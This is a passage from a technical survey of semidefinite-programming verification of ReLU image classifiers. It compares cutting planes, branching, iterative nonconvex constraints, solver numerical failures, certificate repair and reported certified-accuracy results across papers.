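$$x_j(x_j - z_j) \;=\; -\,Q_j \bullet N \;\le\; |\lambda|\; v^\top N v ,$$

where $\bullet$ multiplies matching entries and adds them up. The inequality drops the part of $Q_j$ with the positive eigenvalue, which can only lower the right-hand side. The left-hand side is at least zero because $x_j \ge 0$ and $x_j \ge z_j$. If the nonconvex cut makes $v^\top N v$ zero, the neuron's values satisfy the ReLU equation exactly. If this happens for every neuron, the values form a true run and the bound has no gap.

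On an interval of width $h$, a secant keeps $v^\top N v$ at or below $h^2/4$. By the same inequality, the lifted activation then exceeds $\mathrm{ReLU}(z_j)$ by at most $\tfrac12 h\sqrt{|\lambda|}$, and this bound halves when the interval is halved.

Lan and colleagues compute each interval from the bounds on the individual variables, add one secant per neuron, and solve. If the bound is not positive, they branch:

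1. Among the open subproblems, take the one with the smallest bound.
2. In its solution, find the neuron with the largest $|\lambda|(s - t^2)$.
3. Cut that neuron's interval at the midpoint and solve the program on each half.
4. Repeat until the smallest bound over all open subproblems is positive.

The secants add 500 constraints to the roughly 23,900 already in the 6×100 program. But the secants are dense, and one for a first-layer neuron involves every pair of pixels, which rules out the finer split into one block per pixel.

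The procedure can in principle reach the true optimum, but only by using ever finer intervals, and the number of subproblems can grow exponentially. Halving one interval for each of 500 neurons gives $2^{500}$ combinations. *General Cutting Planes for Bound-Propagation-Based Neural Network Verification*, a 2022 paper on a verifier with linear bounds, describes the more common choice of branching on ReLU neurons, where one subproblem assumes that a neuron is on and the other that it is off. Neither subproblem then has any relaxation error for that neuron, so finitely many splits settle any query.

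The two kinds of split give different bounds on the hand-worked network. Without products, the bound on $c - a$ is 0.207, and the solution that attains it satisfies all the unsplit secants. The direction for $c$ is $a - b + 0.732c$, with an interval from $-1$ to 1.732. Splitting this interval at its midpoint removes every solution that attains 0.207, so the bound falls, but it stays above zero. A single split on whether $c$ is on or off closes the gap, because $c - a = -a \le 0$ when $c = 0$, and $c - a = -b \le 0$ when $c = a - b$.

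A user can get the same effect within Lan and colleagues' scheme by splitting an unstable neuron where $t_j$ equals minus the neuron's bias, instead of at the midpoint. In actual runs of the network, $t_j$ rises with $z_j$ and takes this value exactly when $z_j = 0$, so the neuron is off in the lower branch and on in the upper one. The user can then delete the neuron from the lower branch and add the equality $x_j = z_j$ and its square to the upper one.

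### The iterative method

Lan, Zheng and Lomuscio add just one nonconvex constraint for each pair of adjacent layers. For every pair except the last, they build the direction from the neurons that are always on. Let $g_i$ be the sum of $z_j - x_j$ over those neurons in layer $i+1$, which is zero on every actual run of the network, and let $\delta_i$ be a constant the user picks. The constraint requires the lifted square of $\delta_i + g_i$ to equal the square of its lifted value.

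These constraints are not really nonconvex. The triangle cut already gives $P[g_i] = 0$, so the lifted value is $\delta_i$. The lifted square is

$$\delta_i^2 + 2\delta_i P[g_i] + P[g_i^2] = \delta_i^2 + P[g_i^2],$$

and the constraint reduces to $P[g_i^2] = 0$. That is the square of a linear equality, which is linear in the lifted matrix, and $\delta_i$ has dropped out. A user can add it to any convex relaxation without an iterative algorithm.

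Squaring each neuron's equality separately is stronger than squaring the sum. Take two always-on neurons with separate inputs in $[0, 1]$ and these vectors, whose first coordinate is the height along $\vec e$:

$$\vec z_1 = (\tfrac12, -\tfrac12), \quad \vec z_2 = (\tfrac12, \tfrac12), \quad \vec x_1 = \vec x_2 = (\tfrac12, 0).$$

They satisfy both ReLU equations, and the differences $\vec z_1 - \vec x_1$ and $\vec z_2 - \vec x_2$ cancel in the sum. Neither difference is zero, so the separate squares would exclude this solution.

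Only the last constraint is truly nonconvex. Its direction is the objective $c^\top x_L$ plus the same kind of sum, and it forces the objective's vector onto the line through $\vec e$. Ma and Sojoudi had criticized cuts restricted to the objective's direction because a solution may already satisfy them. This happens in the hand-worked network, where the solution that gives 0.207 has $\vec c - \vec a = (0.207, 0)$, which lies on that line. The other constraint is empty because the first layer has no always-on neurons, so the method still gives 0.207.

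To handle the last constraint, Lan and colleagues solve a series of convex programs. Let $t$ be the lifted value of the objective without its constant $c_0$, $s$ the lifted square for the last direction, and $\delta$ a known lower bound on $t$. Each program minimizes

$$J \;=\; s - 2\delta t + \delta^2 + \alpha \sum_i P[g_i^2] \quad\text{subject to}\quad t \ge \delta,$$

along with all the LayerSDP constraints, where $\alpha$ is a large weight. A true run has $s = t^2$ and every $g_i = 0$, so its $J$ is $(t - \delta)^2$. This cannot be less than the minimum $J^*$. Every true run therefore satisfies $t \ge \delta + \sqrt{J^*}$, and the right-hand side becomes the next $\delta$. The process starts from the LayerSDP bound and stops when the margin is positive or $J^*$ reaches zero.

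Lan and colleagues report the value of $t$ at each program's solution as the bound. This bound is valid if the solver finds the exact optimum, but the updated $\delta$ is at least as tight, because $J^* \ge (t-\delta)^2$. It is also easier to make rigorous, since it needs only a proven lower bound on $J^*$, which the dual program supplies. Using an approximate solution instead is risky. If the true $J^*$ is 0 and the solver returns 0.0001, the square root adds 0.01 to the bound. With $\alpha = 10^5$, the value used in the experiments, an error of $10^{-9}$ in one squared equality is enough to change $J^*$ by 0.0001.

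The extra constraints take little computation. According to the count in Lan and colleagues' own version of the paper, the program's matrices are the same size as LayerSDP's, and it has one more constraint per hidden layer. In the limit, the bounds reach the optimum of the program with these constraints. That optimum can still lie below the true value, as the hand-worked network shows.

### Results on image classifiers

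Both 2023 papers tested the first 100 images and took their activation bounds from VeriNet, a verifier that propagates symbolic bounds. The time cells show LayerSDP's solver time per image, then the new method's.

| Network | PGD accuracy | LayerSDP | Branching | Time | Iterative | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained against PGD | 94% | 91% | 92% | 2,036 → 2,161 s | 92% | 1,866 → 2,471 s |
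| Trained with a linear relaxation | 80% | 80% | 80% | 260 → 284 s | 80% | 145 → 203 s |
| Trained with a gradient bound | 84% | 84% | 84% | 6,643 → 6,800 s | 84% | 6,643 → 10,612 s |
| 6×100 | 91% | 75% | 80% | 1,034 → 1,379 s | 83% | 1,414 → 3,749 s |
| 9×100 | 86% | 35% | 47% | 446 → 625 s | 47% | 446 → 625 s |
| 6×200 | 96% | 92% | 93% | 3,180 → 3,875 s | 94% | 3,180 → 5,597 s |
| 8×1024, $\epsilon = 0.1$ | 89% | 83% | not tested | – | 86% | 1,883 → 2,509 s |
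| 8×1024, $\epsilon = 0.3$ | 34% | 28% | not tested | – | 33% | 404 → 817 s |
| 3×20, CIFAR-10 | 20% | 17% | 18% | 3,663 → 5,315 s | 18% | 3,663 → 4,264 s |

Both methods help most on 6×100 and 9×100, where LayerSDP had the most room for improvement. Elsewhere they certify at most a few more images. On another MNIST network, with two hidden layers of 50 neurons, the iterative method reached the PGD limit at several radii and took about twice as long as LayerSDP.

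The branching was shallow. On 6×100 the average time rose by 345 seconds, which is enough for only one or two branching steps per image if the solver ran all nine rival labels for each image. Lan and colleagues give no results for the secants without branching, so the table doesn't show which of the two produced the gain. The iterative paper similarly doesn't isolate the effect of the squared equalities for always-on neurons, which need no iteration and could account for most of its gain.

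The two entries for 9×100 are identical, 47% in 625 seconds, although the algorithms differ. One may be a copying error, more likely the iterative one. The paper on the iterative algorithm also lists 2.8 iterations per image at 167 seconds each, which together with LayerSDP's 446 seconds comes to about 914 seconds. In every other row of that paper, the total is at least as large as the sum of its parts. The gain from 35% to 47% is therefore safer to cite for branching than for the iterative algorithm.

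Lan and colleagues also write that the iterative method always gives a tighter solution than their earlier product constraints, because a user can add those constraints to it. They did not add them in their experiments. With symbolic bounds, the product constraints had certified 90% on the 6×100 network and 70% on the 9×100 network, more than either nonconvex method.

Branching is more attractive when each subproblem can be solved quickly, as in β-CROWN, which certified 69% on 9×100, against 47% here. More recently, *Affine-Image Propagation for Tight and Scalable Neural Network Verification* (Chiu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) derives linear bounds from a semidefinite relaxation and propagates them through the network without solving the full program. It reports verified accuracy 17% to 57.5% above earlier methods on five MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks, for perturbations measured by Euclidean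 distance, and 27% to 63.5% above them with branch-and-bound.

### Why a local solution is not a certificate

A user could skip secants and give the nonconvex cuts to a general nonlinear solver. But a local solver may return a margin above the global minimum, as in the two-column search for the doubly nonnegative relaxation, so a positive margin proves nothing by itself. In Ma and Sojoudi's version, which maximizes a violation, a local solver may return a value below the global maximum, so a negative value proves nothing by itself.

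Chiu and Zhang (2022), in *Tight Certification of Adversarially Trained Neural Networks via Nonconvex Low-Rank Semidefinite Relaxations*, show how to get a proof from a local solver anyway. They limit the lifted matrix to rank $r$, which makes the program nonconvex but much smaller. Rank one is the original problem, and each higher rank gives an equal or lower optimum, down to the basic relaxation. All these programs have the same dual. As in the two-column method, the solver's multipliers define the matrix $S$ of a weighted-sum certificate. After Chiu and Zhang set any negative multiplier of an inequality to zero, the bound is

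$$\gamma^* \;\ge\; z_0 + R^2 \min\{0,\, \lambda_{\min}(S)\},$$

where $z_0$ is the bound that the multipliers would prove if $S$ had no negative eigenvalue, and $R^2$ is an upper limit on the trace of the lifted matrix. The inequality holds for any multipliers, good or bad, so it does not matter whether the solver found the global minimum.

Whether the point is a global minimum affects only how good the bound is. If it is one, the rank limit is high enough and no pre-activation vanishes at the solution, Chiu and Zhang prove that the multipliers are unique and certify the relaxation's optimum. If the point is not global, the eigenvector for the negative eigenvalue gives a direction for improving it after the rank is raised by one. In their experiments, a rank of at most 10 was enough. On an MNIST network with two hidden layers of 100 neurons, trained against PGD, they certified 762 of 1,000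 images at a Euclidean radius of 1.0. The attack gave an upper limit of 774, and α,β-CROWN, a branch-and-bound verifier, certified 672 within its 300-second limit.

The exact optimum of Chiu and Zhang's low-rank program is at least as tight as the semidefinite relaxation, as they say, but the bound they certify comes from the shared dual and so can never exceed the optimum of the convex relaxation. The rank limit makes the proof faster to find but doesn't strengthen the bound. To certify a bound above the convex optimum, the certificate has to use the nonconvex cut itself. With branching, this requires a separate set of multipliers for each piece, and the pieces must together cover the whole interval.

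## When the solver fails or the problem is too large

In exact arithmetic, a valid cut never worsens the best bound. But solvers round numbers and have limited memory, and adding many cuts makes numerical problems more likely and increases memory use.

An interior-point solver may stall, taking ever smaller steps while the gap between its primal and dual objective values stops shrinking. It may also report success but return a solution that violates the constraints. Ueda and colleagues found that the commercial solver MOSEK returned solutions that violated equalities by millionths, and its settings also tolerate slightly negative eigenvalues. They switched to the open-source solver SDPA because they could not inspect MOSEK's code. If a bound gets worse after the user adds a valid cut, the cause is always solver error, and the user can keep the older bound. The solver may also run out of memory,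 often before it completes one iteration.

A solver prints a primal and a dual objective value, but only the dual value is a candidate for a lower bound. The primal value is the objective at a particular lifted matrix, and it can lie above the relaxation's optimum until the solver converges.

### Strict feasibility

A program is strictly feasible if some feasible $P$ has only positive eigenvalues and satisfies every inequality strictly. Interior-point methods search through such matrices, so they become unreliable when none exist. By a standard theorem, if a program and its dual are both strictly feasible, both have optimal solutions and their optimal values are equal.

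For a ReLU network, the dual problem is always strictly feasible. Bounds on the activations limit the trace of $P$, and the weight on that trace limit can raise every eigenvalue of the certificate matrix as far as necessary. The primal and dual optimal values therefore agree even if every feasible $P$ is singular. However, optimal weights may not exist. The weights can instead grow without limit as the bound approaches its optimum, as they did in the hand-worked network. Losing strict feasibility in the primal therefore harms numerical accuracy but doesn't loosen the relaxation.

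### Interior-point vanishing

Ueda and colleagues tested for strict feasibility by maximizing the smallest eigenvalue of $P$ over all feasible $P$. They call the loss of strict feasibility as networks get deeper "interior-point vanishing". Their test networks had 20 neurons per layer and took images shrunk to 5×5 pixels, and the solver used 512-bit arithmetic. In a second experiment, they used full-size MNIST images and ordinary precision, and counted a program as solved if the gap between the two objective values fell below $10^{-6}$.

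| Layers | Largest possible smallest eigenvalue (average) | Basic relaxation solved | LayerSDP solved | Solved with a tolerance on the ReLU equations | Solved without hidden bounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $2.1\times10^{-5}$ | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 4 | $1.7\times10^{-6}$ | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 6 | $8.1\times10^{-8}$ | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 8 | $3.5\times10^{-9}$ | 98% | 82% | 100% | 100% |
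| 10 | indistinguishable from 0 | 14% | 2% | 100% | 100% |
| 12 | indistinguishable from 0 | 0% | 0% | 78% | 100% |
| 16 | no test finished | 0% | 0% | 24% | 66% |

The eigenvalue falls by a factor of 12 to 23 with every two additional layers. From ten layers on, the computed averages are slightly negative. This must be solver error, because a feasible $P$ has no negative eigenvalues and the correct average is therefore at least zero. The results show an interior that shrinks until the solver cannot find it rather than one that is exactly empty, though the difference matters little when the solver works in ordinary precision.

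The same caution applies to their check on four benchmark networks, which used one query per network and ordinary precision. The values ranged from $-1.8\times10^{-4}$ to $1.1\times10^{-4}$. The true values cannot be negative, so at least one was off by $1.8\times10^{-4}$ or more, which exceeds the largest value measured.

To find the cause, Ueda and colleagues removed constraints and repeated the test. They single out the ReLU equations and the upper bounds on hidden activations. At eight layers, however, removing the ReLU equations left the average almost unchanged, at $3.8\times10^{-9}$, and restricting the bounds to the input layer raised it only to $1.6\times10^{-8}$, and both changes were smaller than the effect of adding two layers.

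Linear relations among neurons may explain why depth matters so much. Running the network on many inputs from the allowed region and averaging the matrices $vv^\top$ gives a matrix that satisfies every valid constraint, so no valid cut can remove it. This matrix has only positive eigenvalues unless some fixed linear relation among the inputs and activations holds on every run. Always-on neurons create such relations, and so do always-off neurons that the bounds failed to identify. Neurons whose activations vary almost together over a small input region approximately satisfy such a relation, which is probably more common in deep layers.

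The user can also use this average to test for an interior without solving a semidefinite program. If the average's smallest eigenvalue is clearly positive, the matrix constraint has an interior no matter which valid cuts the user adds. If not, the eigenvector for that eigenvalue shows which relation to look for. The test needs at least as many runs as $P$ has rows.

### What the remedies recovered

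Ueda and colleagues tried five remedies. Allowing each ReLU equation an error of up to 0.01 worked, and so did deleting the bounds on hidden activations. Replacing ReLU with a leaky version, rescaling the matrix and rescaling the weights made little difference. They report in their abstract that earlier methods failed on 41% of the problems and that the new methods solved 88% of those. Deleting the bounds is enough to account for the whole 88%.

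They do not report how many images each remedy certified, and a program can be solved without certifying its image. Deleting the bounds loosened the result only slightly, but they averaged over queries that every method had solved, which leaves almost no networks deeper than eight layers. Chiu and Zhang found a much larger effect on wider networks, for perturbations measured by Euclidean distance. Without hidden bounds, their relaxation became loose with six hidden layers of 100 neurons and did worse than the linear program with nine. With the bounds, it did much better than the linear program at both depths. Deleting the bounds may therefore make programs for deep networks solvable but give the least useful answers there.

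The success criterion is also stricter than certification requires. For a query with a margin of 1, a gap far larger than $10^{-6}$ is acceptable as long as the user converts the solver's output into a valid proof. This repair, described below, is worth trying before deleting any constraint.

### Equalities, products and near-duplicates

Adding an equality together with its square forces an eigenvalue of $P$ to zero. If the user knows the equality, they can avoid this by replacing $P$ with a smaller matrix. When $a^\top v = 0$ on every run, $Pa = 0$, so the user can write $P = VRV^\top$, where the columns of $V$ span the directions perpendicular to $a$. The new matrix $R$ has one fewer row than $P$, and its eigenvalues can all be positive.

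This is a simple case of facial reduction, a general method for restoring strict feasibility. Ueda and colleagues rejected the general method as impractical because it can require solving further semidefinite programs, but these are unnecessary when the relation is already known. With the layer decomposition, the user can drop an always-on neuron's row from the block that contains its inputs and keep its row in the next block, which preserves the two-layer structure.

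Equalities should also enter the program as equalities. Writing one as two opposite inequalities destroys strict feasibility, because both cannot have room to spare.

Product constraints can also leave the feasible set without an interior, even though they are inequalities. In the hand-worked network, requiring $ab \ge 0$ and $(a-x)(b+x) \ge 0$ forced $a - b = x$ throughout the lifted matrix, which made every feasible $P$ singular. Any relaxation that describes the true runs exactly must reproduce the linear relations among them. A solver may therefore stall because the added products tightened the relaxation, so it is worth checking for a newly forced linear relation before discarding them.

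Near-duplicate products cause a different problem. Two neurons with almost parallel weights can produce almost identical cuts. These leave the interior intact but make the solver's linear equations nearly singular, because only the sum of the two cuts' multipliers matters. A script can scale each cut's coefficients to unit length and drop one cut from each nearly identical pair, which never makes the certificate unsound.

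A rank check will not find these pairs. *Formally Verified Semidefinite Programming* (Hart, 2026) describes a solver that needs linearly independent constraints and can remove dependent ones by Gaussian elimination. But each inequality enters such a solver as an equality with its own extra variable, so even two identical inequalities look independent. The check catches repeated equalities, which are easy to create by accident. If two blocks share 100 neurons, a script that equates the blocks' shared entries one by one writes 10,201 equations, of which 5,051 are unnecessary.

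### From an approximate solution to a proof

A solver's weights rarely make the certificate matrix $S = C - \gamma E - \sum_k \lambda_k Q_k$ exactly positive semidefinite. The correction that Chiu and Zhang use for their local solver also works for an interior-point solver. If the smallest eigenvalue of $S$ is $-\delta$ and $\|v\|^2 \le R^2$ on every true run, then $v^\top S v$ is at least $-\delta R^2$, so the proven bound is $\gamma - \delta R^2$. Bounds $l_j$ and $u_j$ on the inputs and activations give $R^2 = 1 + \sum_j \max(l_j^2, u_j^2)$. It is safer to rebuild $S$ from the original constraints before computing the eigenvalue, because the solver's copy may not match them exactly.

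The neuron $x = \mathrm{ReLU}(z)$ with $z \in [-1,1]$ shows the effect. Its true maximum is 1. Suppose that a solver stops early and reports $x \le 0.99$, with weight $\tfrac12$ on the input bound and $-1$ on the ReLU equation. The claim is false, and a user who trusted it would "prove" that $x$ never reaches 0.995. In the order $1, z, x$, the matrix is

$$S = \begin{pmatrix} 0.49 & 0 & -0.5 \\ 0 & 0.5 & -0.5 \\ -0.5 & -0.5 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

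Its smallest eigenvalue is about $-0.00337$. Here $R^2 = 1 + 1 + 1 = 3$, so the correction is 0.0101 and the repaired bound is $x \le 1.0001$, which is true and almost exact. (For an upper bound, the correction is added.)

On an image classifier, $R^2$ is much larger. For the 6×100 network, if the pixels lie in $[0,1]$ and every hidden activation can reach 10, then $R^2$ is 50,785, and an eigenvalue of $-10^{-6}$ loosens the bound by 0.05. Dathathri and colleagues shift and rescale each variable to $[-1,1]$, which limits $R^2$ to the number of rows, here 1,285. The same eigenvalue then loosens the bound by 0.0013. Rescaling also changes $S$, so a user can compute both corrections and keep the better bound.

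The correction can differ from row to row. If adding $\kappa_j \ge 0$ to the $j$th diagonal entry of $S$, for each $j$, removes the negative eigenvalues, the loss is $\sum_j \kappa_j r_j^2$, where $r_j$ is the largest absolute value of entry $j$ of $v$. In the example, adding 0.01 to the corner entry alone is enough, and the bound becomes exactly 1.

Fast iterative methods such as Lanczos approach the smallest eigenvalue from above, so stopping one early makes the bound too optimistic. Dathathri and colleagues used Lanczos during the search, at 0.2 seconds per step on a large convolutional network, but computed the final bound with a full eigendecomposition, which took five minutes. Even a full eigendecomposition has rounding error, so a strict proof needs an allowance for it or a checker that controls it. Hart cites such a checker, which Martin-Dorel and Roux verified in the proof assistant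 Rocq, but it covers only a restricted class of problems.

### A first-order method for the dual

Since any nonnegative weights yield a bound after the repair, a solver can search over the weights directly without storing $P$. Dathathri and colleagues built SDP-FO on this idea in 2020. It improves the repaired bound by taking gradient steps on the weights, resetting negative weights to zero after each step. Each gradient requires the eigenvector for the smallest eigenvalue of $S$, which the Lanczos algorithm finds by multiplying $S$ by vectors. Each multiplication takes about as much computation as a forward and backward pass through the network.

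SDP-FO's memory use therefore grows in proportion to the number of activations, while an interior-point solver's grows with the fourth power. Dathathri and colleagues estimate that an interior-point solver would need about 10 petabytes for 10,000 activations. On an adversarially trained convolutional MNIST network of that size, SDP-FO certified 87.8% of images and the linear program certified 0.4%, while 95.2% withstood the attack. On a CIFAR-10 network with about 20,000 activations, SDP-FO certified 32.8%, while 64.0% withstood the attack. On networks small enough to run both solvers, SDP-FO's bounds were only slightly worse than the interior-point ones, so Dathathri and colleagues attribute most of the remaining gap to the relaxation rather than the solver.

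The method needs tuning. On one network, the gradients for the ReLU weights were around 1,000 while the final weights were around 0.01, so Dathathri and colleagues cut the learning rate for those weights tenfold on all fully connected networks. They used one optimizer for fully connected networks and another for convolutional ones, and ran them for 15,000 to 150,000 steps. On a single GPU, a query took up to 15 minutes for a fully connected network and up to three hours for a convolutional one.

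Extra inequalities suit this design because each adds one weight and one term to the function, and there is no system of equations that grows with the number of constraints. The user can start from the old weights, set the weight of every new cut to zero, and keep the best bound found so far, so a new cut never makes the reported bound worse. However, Dathathri and colleagues did not test product constraints. Imposing all of them would require a weight for every pair of variables, so memory use would no longer be linear. Each new family of cuts may also need its own learning rate.

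### A low-rank search with a global check

Chiu and Zhang's low-rank method from 2022 stores the lifted matrix as $P = UU^\top$, where $U$ has only $r$ columns. For a network with 784 inputs and 200 hidden neurons, this takes fewer than 10,000 numbers at $r = 10$, instead of nearly half a million. The method initializes the first column of $U$ with the result of a PGD attack and the others with small random numbers.

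The eigenvalue check makes the search global. If $S$ has no negative eigenvalue at a local minimum, the repaired bound equals the objective value there, so no feasible matrix of any rank can do better. Otherwise, the method adds a column and continues along the eigenvector for the negative eigenvalue. In the experiments, ten columns were enough to reduce the gap to about $10^{-8}$, but a guarantee for every case can require a number of columns proportional to the square root of the matrix size. The search can also get stuck at a point where a pre-activation is zero.

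This method works less well with extra inequalities. Chiu and Zhang ran it on networks with two hidden layers, with and without 200 quadratic bounds, one per hidden neuron. Adding the bounds multiplied the average time by between 1.4 and 7.5, though the average never exceeded four minutes per image on a laptop. The improvement was often worth the extra time. On a normally trained network at a Euclidean radius of 0.5, the bounds raised the number of certified images from 534 to 696 out of 1,000. Product constraints are harder to add, because they again require searching for suitable weights, as Zhang and colleagues had to do for the doubly nonnegative relaxation.

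### Newer solvers and smaller programs

Hart's solver, from November 2026, is the first with a formal proof of correctness. Hart wrote the program by hand, and the AI model Claude wrote the entire proof. The solver uses a first-order method that alternately updates the weights and the matrix $S$. Unlike an interior-point solver, it solves the same linear system at every iteration, but that system still grows with the number of constraints.

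The proof guarantees that when the solver stops because it has passed its accuracy test, the solution satisfies the optimality conditions up to small errors. The proof ignores rounding error and does not establish convergence, which again depends on strict feasibility. A robustness certificate would therefore still need the eigenvalue correction and an allowance for rounding.

Another response is to shrink the program. *Fast SDP certification of neural networks* (Boyer, Rambour and colleagues, 2026) handles all rival labels in one program, so a single solve replaces one solve per label. The program has a variable $\beta_j$ for each rival, which is 1 for the most dangerous rival and 0 for the others. These variables add one row per rival to the last block.

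They also remove always-on neurons by substituting their linear expressions. This creates products between distant layers. They replace these products with McCormick bounds, which keeps the two-layer blocks but loses some tightness. The paper prints the lower and upper McCormick bounds swapped, and using them as printed would remove true runs. For the layered program with some product constraints, removing always-on neurons cut the solving time by more than half.

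The benefit of the single program depends on the number of labels. On a network for CIFAR-100, which has 100 labels, it took 2,091 seconds per image and certified 121 of the 139 images that the network classified correctly. LayerSDP took 72,136 seconds on the one image tested, and MOSEK failed on the basic relaxation without the layer split, on a machine with 264 GB of memory. The single program can be the worse choice on MNIST, which has ten labels. On a 9×100 network, it took 5,896 seconds per image and certified 25 of 96 images, while LayerSDP took 559 seconds per image and certified 41. Boyer and colleagues expect further speedups from solvers that run on GPUs and propose a conic bundle method, another first-order approach, as the next step.

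SDP-CROWN, by Chiu and colleagues, and its 2026 successor, affine-image propagation, propagate linear bounds instead of solving a large semidefinite program. They have no large lifted matrix to store and no feasible set that could lose its interior, but they also have no place to add a constraint on the product of two chosen neurons.

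## Comparing what each kind of cut buys

The experiments with semidefinite cuts give certified accuracy and solver time for nearly every network. We can compare accuracy gains by the fraction of the gap between LayerSDP's certified accuracy and PGD accuracy that each cut closes. We can compare solver times by dividing the time with the cut by LayerSDP's time in the same paper, which cancels some of the differences between computers.

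### Gain and cost in one table

The two networks below gave the cuts the most room to improve on LayerSDP.

| Change | Bounds | 6×100: points gained | Time ratio | 9×100: points gained | Time ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sharper bounds, no cuts | interval → symbolic | 15 of 31 (48%) | not reported | 13 of 64 (20%) | not reported |
| Products between layers | interval | 22 of 31 (71%) | 1.74 | 34 of 64 (53%) | 1.52 |
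| Products between layers | symbolic | 15 of 16 (94%) | 1.74, from interval bounds | 35 of 51 (69%) | 1.52, from interval bounds |
| Eigenvector secants with branching | symbolic | 5 of 16 (31%) | 1.33 | 12 of 51 (24%) | 1.40 |
| Iterative nonconvex method | symbolic | 8 of 16 (50%) | 2.65 | 12 of 51 (24%) | doubtful |

The product rows come from the 2022 paper by Lan and colleagues, who timed the products only with interval bounds. The branching row comes from one of their 2023 papers, and the iterative row from the other.

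Products give the largest gains for a moderate increase in solver time. Dividing the extra solver time by the number of newly certified images gives the time per new image, measured here in average LayerSDP runs. With interval bounds, where the times and accuracies match, products took about 3.3 runs per new image on 6×100 and 1.5 on 9×100. Branching took about 6.7 and 3.3 runs, and the iterative method took about 21 on 6×100.

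The triangle cut has no row because LayerSDP already contains it. The 2023 branching paper allows a rough estimate of the cut's effect, since it lists the basic relaxation at 52% on 6×100 and 22% on 9×100, but it does not specify which activation bounds the basic relaxation used. The cut added 8 points on 6×100 and none on 9×100 if they were interval bounds, or 23 and 13 points if they were symbolic. The times do not help, because four of the basic relaxation's times are identical to those in the 2022 paper, which used a different computer.

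### Why these ratios are uncertain

Certified accuracy measures the relaxation gap only indirectly, because an image counts as certified when the bound is positive for all nine rival labels. A cut that raises a bound from $-0.01$ to $0.01$ can add a certified image, while one that raises it from $-5$ to $-1$ adds none. The same cut can therefore look strong on a network whose bounds lie just below zero and useless on one whose bounds lie far below it.

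PGD accuracy is only an upper limit on the number of robust images, so the true distances may be shorter. This hardly matters on 6×100, because the products certified 90 images and the limit is 91. The uncertainty is larger on 9×100, where β-CROWN certified 69 images. The true distance from LayerSDP to the number of robust images is therefore between 34 and 51 points, and branching closed between 24% and 35% of it.

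With 100 test images, small gains are also uncertain. If a cut certifies one more image out of 100, a 95% confidence interval for its gain on all such images is about 0.2% to 5.4%. For 12 more images the interval is 7% to 20%, and for 35 it is 26% to 45%. Products' lead over branching on 9×100 is therefore unlikely to be chance, assuming the radius was the same in both papers. The one-image gains on several other networks are weak evidence of which method is better.

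The times vary far more between papers than the cuts can explain. These are the solver times for LayerSDP alone, in seconds per image:

| Network | Batten and colleagues, 2021 | Lan and colleagues, 2022 | Lan and colleagues, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6×100 | 545 | 1,900 | 1,034 |
| 9×100 | 470 | 7,119 | 446 |
| Trained with a linear relaxation | 12 | 145 | 260 |

The slowest time is 3.5 times the fastest on 6×100, 16 times on 9×100 and 21 times on the third network, while no cut in the first table multiplied the time by more than 2.65. The papers used three different computers, and only Batten and colleagues balanced the matrix blocks with SparseCoLO.

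The activation bounds probably matter too. Interval bounds get looser with every layer, so in a deep network they identify fewer inactive neurons and leave a larger program. That would explain why 9×100 took almost four times as long as 6×100 in 2022, but less time than 6×100 in the other two papers. It also means the ratio of 1.52 probably comes from a larger program than the one that certified 70%.

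A time ratio also depends on when the user stops each method. Splitting more intervals makes the branching method more accurate but slower, so its row shows only one possible tradeoff between accuracy and time. The same is true of the row for the products, which uses 20% of the inter-layer cuts.

### What a fair test would hold fixed

A fair comparison would run every cut on the same networks, images and radii, with the same activation bounds and inactive neurons removed. It would also use the same layer decomposition, solver, accuracy setting, computer and time limit. Several hundred images would be enough to separate gains of a few points.

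The test should record the bound for every image and rival label, as well as the number of certificates. Suppose LayerSDP gives a bound of $-2$, a cut raises it to $-0.5$, and the best attack finds a margin of $1$. The true worst-case margin is at most $1$, so the relaxation gap was at most $3$ and the cut closed at least half of it, even though the bound is still negative and certifies nothing. On small networks, an exact verifier could replace the attack and give the exact gap.

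The cuts also need testing in combination, because in the hand-worked network one product was useless alone but necessary for the final proof. Nobody has published a test of products together with branching. A complete comparison would include a branch-and-bound verifier with the same time limit, since a user could spend the extra hours running that instead.

### Cutting planes inside branch and bound

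β-CROWN and similar verifiers branch on ReLU neurons and compute the linear bounds for each subproblem on a GPU. *General Cutting Planes for Bound-Propagation-Based Neural Network Verification* introduced GCP-CROWN, which lets such a verifier use any linear cut. A cut can involve pre-activations, activations and an indicator $a_j$ for each unstable neuron, which is 1 if the neuron is on and 0 if it is off. Each cut gets a nonnegative weight, as in a semidefinite certificate, and any choice of weights gives a sound bound. But the method needs no lifted matrix and no eigenvalue check.

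GCP-CROWN takes its cuts from a general solver for mixed-integer programs, which optimize over both continuous and whole-number variables. On large networks, that solver may reach its time limit before it returns any cuts. Zhou, Brix and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-bound Inferred Cutting Planes*, avoid this with BICCOS, which derives cuts from the search itself. Suppose the verifier proves the property for the subproblem in which neurons 1 and 3 are both off. Any remaining counterexample must have at least one of them on, so

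$$a_1 + a_3 \ge 1 .$$

In general, if a proved subproblem has a set $A$ of neurons on and a set $B$ off, the cut is

$$\sum_{j\in A} a_j - \sum_{j\in B} a_j \le |A| - 1 .$$

This cut is often useless at first. If the verifier began by splitting on neuron 1, every subproblem on the other side of the split has $a_1 = 1$ and already satisfies $a_1 + a_3 \ge 1$. BICCOS therefore tries to shorten the cut by dropping the splits that contributed least to the bound and checking whether the proof still works. If the proof needs only neuron 3 to be off, the cut becomes $a_3 = 1$, which helps throughout the search. BICCOS also explores the splits nearest the root first, because they give shorter cuts, and begins with several small search trees that share their cuts.

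Unlike the semidefinite cuts, a BICCOS cut can exclude true runs of the network. This is sound because the verifier has already proved the property for those runs. A user could add such a cut to a semidefinite program after adding an indicator variable for each neuron involved. A positive bound would then complete the proof, but it would no longer be a lower bound on $\gamma^*$, because the cut may exclude the worst run.

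Zhou and colleagues compared the methods on competition benchmarks and on the convolutional networks that Dathathri and colleagues used for their first-order semidefinite solver, SDP-FO. All perturbations in the table are measured pixel by pixel. The times are averages over the queries each method verified.

| Benchmark | Upper limit | β-CROWN | GCP-CROWN | BICCOS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, CNN-A-Adv | 76.5% | 71.0% (3.5 s) | 70.5% (7.3 s) | 75.5% (13.4 s) |
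| CIFAR-10, CNN-A-Mix | 53.0% | 42.5% (4.8 s) | 47.5% (9.7 s) | 48.5% (10.3 s) |
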